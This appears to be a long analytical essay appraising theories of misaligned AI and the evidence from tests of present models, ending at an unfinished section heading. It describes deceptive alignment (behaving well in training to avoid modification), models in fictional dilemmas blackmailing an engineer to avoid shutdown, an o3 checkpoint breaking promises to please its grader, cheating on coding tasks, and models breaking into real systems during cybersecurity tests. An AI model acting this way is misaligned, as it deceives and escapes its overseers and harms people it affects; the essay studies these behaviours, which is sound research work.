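The main worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that nobody will change its aims. Suppose a model wants to reach corner B of a grid, but its developers train it to reach corner A, and it will make two trips in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B on the first trip, the developers will change its aim, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on both training trips, they will leave its aim alone, and it can then reach B three times. This makes sense only if the model cares about later trips, knows what the training rewards and expects the threat of modification to end.

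Hubinger and his colleagues mostly discussed reinforcement learning and assumed that a dangerous model would represent its objective explicitly. They said it was unclear whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for a model to have coherent aims. They also said that no existing system was a dangerous optimiser of this kind, and that nobody knew whether future systems would be.

### What developers built instead

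Developers trained the leading AI systems of the 2020s on an enormous amount of human writing, then adjusted their behaviour with further training. They did not give the systems a utility function. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call hard-wired utility functions that would make an AI predictable "a technological fantasy".

These systems could also tell what people meant by an instruction long before they were superhuman. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence with this goal and say whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours.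 It refused and said it would aim to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understood what a person giving the instruction would want, but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because the model only had to describe its conduct.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adapts the older theory to trained systems. It keeps the argument about survival and resources, repeating Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds a difficulty specific to training. Developers reward useful results, which seeking power often produces, and if they penalise power-seeking when they notice it, the model might learn to seek power discreetly.

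The most prominent recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to the summary in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, they argue that current methods will give AI many strange and complicated drives, that the world these drives favour would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could create that world. Bostrom's example of the digit-calculating AI also ends in disaster, but that AI has one simple goal instead of many complicated ones.

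| Claim in the older theory | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and resources help with most goals | Kept | It is a claim about means and ends, so changes in how developers build AI hardly affect it |
| An AI could be highly intelligent and have almost any goal | Kept | It concerns what is possible, which present models cannot refute |
| An AI may know what its developers want without wanting it too | Kept | Models clearly have much of the knowledge, but their motives are disputed |
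| Bad goals come mainly from badly written instructions | Changed | Models usually interpret instructions sensibly, so the concern is now about what they learn in training |
| An AI will have an explicit utility function | Changed | Developers do not write one, and recent versions expect many learned drives instead |
| Simple goals are easier to build than human-like dispositions | Dropped | The most capable systems learned to imitate people, and none cares only about the digits of pi |

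Present models could hardly have contradicted the claims that survived, so their survival is weak evidence for the theories. The claims that had to change were more specific about how AI would be built and what would go wrong, and defenders can fairly reply that the details of any theory are the first part to be revised. But a forecast of disaster also requires future systems to have dangerous goals, which the surviving claims do not show.

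### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad finds money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing that power-seeking AI will cause disaster must show that AI systems will lack comparable restraints.

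An AI can be misaligned but harmless, for example if it values green tea slightly too much. To be catastrophic, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything we might lose. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong aims, but argues that no example so far comes close to misalignment this severe.

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved theorems about agents that choose the best available actions for a given set of rewards. They found that most ways of arranging the rewards favour keeping more options open. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any one of four permanent outcomes, each with a different reward, and one of the four is being switched off. Being switched off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of rewards. With 100 outcomes,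 it has the highest reward in 1 per cent.

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. Turner and his colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. They conjecture that such agents will gather resources at others' expense, but their theorems don't prove it.

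His other objections concern the counting. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with a "Dreamland" of 97 harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, which the AI can enter but never leave. Only three of the 100 outcomes lie outside Dreamland, so the AI would enter it under 97 per cent of the arrangements. If the counting argument is sound, developers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states of this kind. If a clever AI would treat all 97 states as much the same, then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of outcomes. The estimate of danger from past inventions had the same weakness, since it changed tenfold depending on whether one counted broad categories or individual inventions.

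Developers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and hates the idea of robbing her. Those values could be swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with them reversed. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are dangerous is not the probability that training will produce a dangerous one. This objection seems right, and it is the most damaging one to the theorems as forecasts. It doesn't show that training will produce safe goals, which depends on how well training works.

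Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited value for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked.

### Whether the argument ever depended on the design

*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that they developed their theory for a different kind of AI. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky described hand-coded AI, and for years he was sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. In 2006 he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it rewrote itself. The book now argues that AI will have strange values because developers grow it through training instead of designing it by hand. Collier objects that the conclusion has not changed, and calls the thesis "selectively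 permeable to evidence".

An engineer might predict that a bridge will collapse because its steel is too thin, then learn that the bridge is concrete. The bridge may still collapse, but the engineer now needs evidence that the concrete is too weak. If the engineer remains just as confident, either the new reason happens to be as strong as the old one, or the confidence never depended much on either.

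Defenders prefer to say that the argument never depended on the AI's design. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a partly critical review, considers the book strongest where it argues that a superintelligence that can carry out long-term plans and has no particular wish for people to flourish would be fatal, however anyone built it. This conditional claim is plausible. Lawfare's review points out that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first and third of these depend a great deal on how developers build AI.

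Yudkowsky and Soares discuss training on human text in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, a page on the book's website. They allow that human ideas might become mixed up with an AI's drives, but reply that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that even a small amount of concern would have to be of precisely the right kind. Their main disagreement with Thorstad is over how precise an AI's values need to be. He thinks a moderately good moral education would be enough for an AI to see that disempowering humanity is wrong and act accordingly, while they think almost any error would be fatal. Showing that models understand morality can't settle this, because the orthogonality thesis already allows an AI to understand morality and not care about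 it.

They also rely on an analogy with evolution, as Hubinger and his colleagues did. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, but it produced people who often choose to have few children or none. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and have an interest in the answer, but the difference is real. Hubinger and his colleagues pointed it out in 2019 and warned that their analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. The difference makes evolution a weaker guide to how far an AI's aims will depart from the intended ones, but it does not show that the aims will be right, because direct training sometimes produces the wrong aim too.

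### A standard for judging revisions

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge disputes like this. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments led to new predictions and some of these came true, and *degenerating* if they only explained what was already known. Proposing Neptune to save Newton's theory was progressive because it predicted where astronomers would find a new planet.

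The core claim of early theories of misaligned AI is that highly capable AI systems with goals will tend to seek power at our expense. The assumptions that can be revised without abandoning this claim include those about how developers build AI and where its goals come from.

Some of the theory's predictions were made several years before researchers tested language models for the predicted behavior. Omohundro said in 2008 that AI systems would resist being switched off, and Hubinger and his colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019. Hubinger and his colleagues also foresaw that a model might fully understand its developers' objective without adopting it, so not every version of the theory expected AI to misunderstand us.

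Barnett and his colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly. According to *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky doubted that methods like those behind ChatGPT would lead to AGI, although he thought the money going into AI might fund the discovery of something that would. A theory about superintelligence does not have to predict how it will be developed, but a forecaster who was surprised by how AI developed has less reason to be confident about the outcome.

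Omohundro's version of the theory ruled out very little in practice. If a capable system accepts being switched off, a supporter can say that it was not yet "sufficiently advanced", or that its developers had "explicitly counteracted" the drive to avoid being switched off. Saying that a system behaves *as if* it maximises utility does not rule out much either, because, as Hubinger and his colleagues note, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

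According to Hubinger and his colleagues, a model would not pretend to be aligned to protect its aims if it cared only about its present task or did not know that it was in training. Researchers can vary what a model knows and see whether its behaviour changes. The claim that a model searches internally for ways to achieve an explicit objective is harder to test because, as they admitted, nobody had a precise, general definition of an optimiser.

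Critics object most to the versions of these theories that concern only superintelligence. Supporters can answer that AI is different from past technologies whose safety record critics cite, that a clever enough AI will find a way around any practical obstacle, and that a superintelligence will be different from today's well-behaved models. Each answer could be correct, but if someone accepts all of them without separate evidence for each, no observation could count against their theory.

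Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in present models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users, and say that their theory of alien drives predicts exactly this. Barnett and his colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives at least as well. If both theories make the behaviour equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the list doesn't favour either one. It is still evidence against the view that making AI safe would be easy.

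Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence, because developers train models to be friendly whatever their underlying motives. They are partly right, because behaviour that developers did not train for is usually more revealing. But if bad behaviour supports a theory, its absence must count against that theory at least a little. Suppose the alien theory gives a 50 per cent chance that a year of ordinary use will reveal a model plotting serious harm, and a rival theory gives 10 per cent. After a year without such a discovery, someone who began with equal confidence in both should lower their credence in the alien theory to 36 per cent. A supporter could say that the alien theory also gives only 10 per cent, because a clever AI would hide its plans, but then discovering a plot would not favour it over the rival theory.

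The 2019 revision added a prediction that came true, that an agent could keep its skill in new surroundings but pursue the wrong thing. Its example of the red doors was imaginary, but in 2022 researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and then put it in places with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were common, cut them down so fast in new surroundings that it destroyed the forest. These errors occurred even though training, unlike evolution, had adjusted the agents' parameters directly.

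This is progress by Lakatos's standard, but it is limited. Thorstad points out that such examples often rely on very simple systems, and he expects broader training to reduce these errors. The experiments confirm that aims can generalise badly, but they do not confirm the explanation, because they showed only the agents' behaviour and not whether the agents were searching for ways to achieve an objective represented inside them.

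Most of the 2025 book's evidence is behaviour that people had already seen, and its most important predictions concern systems that do not yet exist. By Lakatos's standard, the work that grew out of the 2019 paper is progressive, while the general argument about superintelligence has mostly been restated. Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme could recover, and its hard core might still be true. But the agent that hoarded keys does not justify high confidence in disaster, because a theory on which AI makes only modest and correctable errors would have predicted its behaviour just as well.

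Yudkowsky and Soares make few predictions about weaker systems because, they argue, engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to defeat us, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and his colleagues reply that there are many stages between these two levels of power, and that AI systems at those stages would let developers find and correct mistakes. Their example of intermediate power is Microsoft, which no one could easily switch off but which is far too weak to take over the world. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that an AI that tries to take over and fails might teach us something, but would not give us experience with one strong enough to succeed.

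That answer is correct, but it also discounts evidence in the defenders' favour. If weaker systems reveal almost nothing about stronger ones, then a present model's behaviour, whether blackmail or good conduct, is almost no evidence about whether future systems will be disastrous or safe.

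## What tests of present models show about stronger ones

Most people think weaker AI systems reveal something about stronger ones. Developers test each new model for bad behaviour, and both optimists and pessimists cite the results. A test supports a forecast about a stronger model only if the results favour one explanation of the present model's behaviour over the others, and the same cause operates in the stronger model. Ordinary tests often don't meet the first condition, because a model can behave well or badly for several reasons.

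### How much an agent's behaviour can reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what anyone can infer about an AI by watching it. The assumptions favour the observer. The AI always takes the action it expects to score best on some goal, and the observer can see how well each action scores. The AI has also learned exactly what each action leads to in its training environment, a condition called grounding. The observer can watch the AI there indefinitely, but cannot see its internal model of cause and effect.

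In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients it learns from, 40 per cent have healthy blood pressure. A cures half of these patients and B cures all of them, while each treatment cures a third of the rest. B is better overall, so the AI prescribes B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure.

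The AI has never seen what happens to the other 60 per cent once a drug has corrected their blood pressure. B looks like the obvious choice for them too, since it cured everyone with healthy blood pressure. But two internal models fit everything that happened in training, and the AI might have learned either. In one, B works for most of the 60 per cent. In the other, B works only for people whose blood pressure was healthy to begin with, and A cures everyone whose pressure the drug has corrected.

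| Patients | A cures | B cures | AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under both internal models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Taking the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Taking the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can still set limits on what the AI expects. Let q be the share of training patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and s the share of those patients that a treatment cured. At worst, the treatment cures none of the others, and at best it cures all of them:

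qs ≤ cure rate the AI expects ≤ qs + (1 − q)

This gives a range of 40 to 100 per cent for B and 20 to 80 per cent for A. The ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either. If 80 per cent of the training patients had already had healthy blood pressure, the ranges would be 80 to 100 per cent for B and 40 to 60 per cent for A, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. So predictions are more reliable when the new situation was common in training.

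Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the observer has watched the AI in several environments. It widens if the AI's knowledge is slightly wrong, or if its goal only roughly matches the one the observer has recorded. The AI's behaviour rules out nothing if the observer has no idea how its real goal is related to the recorded one, or if the AI learns that its environment has changed but nobody can specify how.

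These results concern only what is possible. An observer may still have good reason to think one internal model more likely than another, but that reason has to come from something other than the AI's behaviour in training, such as knowledge of how the drugs work. The theorems also cover only one AI in a new setting, whereas a stronger AI would differ in its internal model as well.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about a "model spec", a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specs, so someone who examined only the examples could not have predicted which values each model would adopt.

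### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as questions about power or society. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

Weakened safety training can't fully explain why the extra training makes models misaligned. If the extra training wore away a model's safety training, much as a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules) gets around it, the model should also help with openly harmful requests. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarizing later research, reports that the models can still refuse such requests while becoming more misaligned in broader conversation.

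Models still became broadly misaligned when researchers replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a special connection between insecure code and malice. It appeared in three families of models from different companies. Researchers could also produce it with a single rank-1 adapter, which is close to the smallest adjustment this training method allows, so broad misalignment may require only a simple change inside a model.

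Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined a model before its narrow training to learn why it later went wrong on some questions more than others. They recorded the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text) that each question produced, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be after the training. The misalignment thus seems to come partly from the bad examples and partly from what the model had already learned. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task just as well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example.

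Each of these studies tested a case where the explanations predicted different results. Training twenty more models on insecure code would have shown how common the effect was, but not whether code had anything to do with it. The latest results also make it harder to extrapolate to stronger models. If a model's earlier learning affects how far the damage spreads, a stronger model, which will have learned different things, might respond much better or much worse to the same bad examples.

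### Pleasing the grader or obeying the developer

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both motives produce the same behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

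In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They could not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the statement or realise it was being tested. In one trial, a model said it should side with users because that was what graders would reward.

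Researchers generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and academic papers and trained models on them, so that the models learned their claims as background knowledge. The documents described what the grader and other people wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

Early attempts failed because they gave a model beliefs about only one party. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. The team therefore gave the grader and a rival party opposite preferences, and trained another copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped.

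In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The team ran the test on two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, as a share of attempts.

| What the documents claimed | A grader-pleaser would | A developer-pleaser would | Early version | Late version |
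|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Break the promise | Keep it | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | Keep the promise | Break it | 24% | 9% |

The two motives predict opposite patterns, and the late version clearly follows the grader's. Swapping the beliefs changed the late version's rate of promise-breaking by 78 percentage points and the early version's by 16. The late version's gap was also much larger in another test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

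Before testing honesty, the team had measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. Later versions of the models sided more strongly than early ones with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, those choices would probably have shifted too.

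Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to have known motives. One was trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three motives correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it put the grader slightly ahead of users even for the model trained to please users. The team attributes this to that model's training, which had taken hold less firmly than the others'. They may be right, but they used known cases to find out when the method goes wrong, and the check is less demanding if a wrong answer can be attributed to the model's training.

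A better check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat. With this training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood had already noticed that the model with the larger rise had developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short and simple tasks. The team also had to adjust its documents and training many times before the method worked. If someone applied it to a new model and found no gap, the model might not be a reward-seeker, or the method might have failed.

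The experiment also doesn't distinguish between several possible motives. A model might want high scores for their own sake, or it might want them so that nobody changes it before it can pursue some other aim, which is the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and his colleagues described in 2019. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in these tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. So we can be fairly confident that the late version of o3 was not simply doing what it thought its developers wanted, but much less confident about what it was pursuing instead.

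### Which alignment training carries over

A good test score can hide the same kind of ambiguity about training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that learned an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down sometimes tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to find the cause and correct it.

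Kutasov and his colleagues considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, whether training for other skills had done so, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now mostly blame a gap. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had involved ordinary chat, so it had not taught them how to act when they could use tools on their own. The researchers think the models, in this unfamiliar setting, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI from human writing, including science fiction.

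Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other dilemmas in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that further reinforcement learning improved behaviour. But that experiment used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so it is weak evidence about whether training for other skills had contributed to the misbehaviour.

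In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) report what looks like a different cause of blackmail. They studied a version of Gemini trained to imitate answers from another model, its teacher, and traced the blackmail largely to that teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers do not know which features of the data pass the behaviour on. Someone who knew only that both companies' models had resorted to blackmail could not have predicted which remedy would work on either.

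The Anthropic team compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
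| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

The advice row is the most informative because its conversations are so unlike the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only has to talk about it, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act. An AI that had only memorised how to respond to one kind of scenario should not have improved this much.

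Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, never did on the same tests. Their scores on the dilemmas alone would have suggested that they were equally safe, but in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The Anthropic team concludes that training a model on situations like those in a test can stop the misbehavior being tested without fixing the underlying problem, and make that problem harder to detect.

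Anthropic has used the broader methods on every model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But most of the controlled experiments used its small and medium-sized models, and the team has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The team also does not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

The results also leave open the question that Højmark and his colleagues raised. A model that had come to care about honesty would improve on these tests, but so might one that had learned what sort of ethical reasoning graders like. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by taking a model trained on the advice conversations and giving it contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards.

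### Which traits training favours

Researchers can also study the process that produces a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) states that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and explains that the organisation therefore now gives priority to how trends in training shape behaviour. This is reasonable as a statement about tests alone, but the o3 experiment was itself a set of tests, and it revealed a trend because the team repeated it at several points in training.

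Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that spreading the same amount of training over more varied tasks will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

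Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can earn a reward in all of them. If developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised trick has only 100 chances, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn a reward in all 10,000. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, also leads to the hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over, and this threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

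The framework's prediction doesn't necessarily conflict with the Anthropic team's finding that variety helps, because the prediction concerns variety in reinforcement learning generally, while the team varied the situations in which a model learns to behave well. When they added more varied instructions and descriptions of unused tools to chat-based safety training, behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster. If developers instead add new tasks mainly to make models more capable, many more graders score the model, but it doesn't necessarily learn more about how to behave. A forecaster who knows only that future training will be more varied therefore can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour.

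The framework's developers report that measurements on several models and training methods support it. A correct advance prediction about a much larger model would be stronger evidence.

### Models that entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. OpenAI reported similar behaviour by its models.

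Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a sceptical newsletter, describes two interpretations of these events. One is that the companies ran their tests incompetently and failed to secure their networks. The other is that the models are close to escaping their makers' control. Sam attributes the second, more alarming view to the companies themselves and adds that cynics regard their admissions as publicity stunts.

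Both readings could be partly right. Poor security explains how the models were able to reach real systems, but not why they carried on once there were signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

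This is less alarming than an attempted escape but worse than an innocent mistake. The lack of visible concealment favours recklessness over a deliberate plan, but only to the extent that investigators would have noticed a plan. If a scheming model would have left signs of concealment half the time and a reckless one never would, finding none halves the odds of scheming relative to recklessness. If a scheming model would have left signs only 10 per cent of the time, finding none lowers those odds by just a tenth. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and reasonable people could disagree about how obvious it was that the situation was real.

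The incidents were accidents, so nobody had designed them to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test the explanations by repeating the task in a sealed environment with increasingly strong evidence that the systems were real. A model that had made an honest mistake should stop as the evidence mounted, whereas a reckless one would continue. Researchers could also vary what the model believed about how a grader would score an abandoned task. If that changed its behaviour, reward-seeking would be a better explanation than indifference to harm.

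### From a present model to a stronger one

More data cannot help researchers choose between two theories that predict the same results. If reward-seeking and obedience to developers both make a correct answer 95 per cent likely on an ordinary coding task, even 10,000 correct answers are no evidence for one over the other. Højmark and his colleagues needed only about 300 attempts under each set of beliefs to get a clear result on promise-breaking, because they had found a situation in which the two theories made different predictions. Researchers can check in advance whether a test will distinguish between theories by writing down what each one predicts. They also need to know how often their method would detect a real effect, or a negative result will mean little.

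Even a decisive experiment identifies the cause of behaviour only in the model tested. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares researchers who deliberately train misaligned models with biologists who use animals to study human disease. Biologists can check their findings in people, but AI researchers cannot examine the future system. The post suggests creating test models with a plausible version of the training that might produce a dangerous model. This is sensible, but deciding what is plausible requires forecasting how developers will train their models.

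Højmark and his colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and models are becoming more aware of their situation. Their forecast assumes that other training runs will resemble o3's, and that the pressure towards reward-seeking will keep outweighing developers' efforts to counter it. The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect such training would remove. Checking the forecast also requires a method that still works on stronger models, and the team warns that more capable models may notice that researchers have implanted their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

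Even without these assumptions, the o3 experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. That will remain true however developers train their next models, so they can reasonably check every new model for the problem. But to estimate how likely a particular future model is to have it, or how much harm would follow, they need a theory of training that has already made successful predictions about models stronger than the ones used to develop it.

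## Estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity

No tested theory of AI yields a probability of human extinction, but many people have estimated one. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 5. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. Their estimates varied much less, with a median of 10 per cent and the middle 90 per cent falling between 3.5 and 15.8. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. The similarity of their estimates therefore adds very little to the human estimates they were trained on.

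### The long-range forecasts of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced more careful estimates because participants spent months on the questions and had to explain their reasoning. The medians below are from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. "Extinction" means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

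| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

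Different views about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

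The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median probability of 0.088 per cent for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24 per cent. These results would support low estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict the distant future well, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they do. The best fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters earned their high scores by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

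Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust either. Once 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although they could win money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That fits their explanation, but people would also forecast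 this way if they held a coherent theory that makes different predictions from its rivals only about much stronger AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's choice of participants and wording of questions may also have affected the estimates. In the discussion under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another cited a public survey in which asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages made estimates of extinction about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor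 of 1,000.

More recent estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on its panel in May and June 2026 gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. "Slow" meant that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" that it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If those were the only possibilities, someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent should raise the chance of catastrophe from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent, which is less than double.

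### Eight weeks of argument

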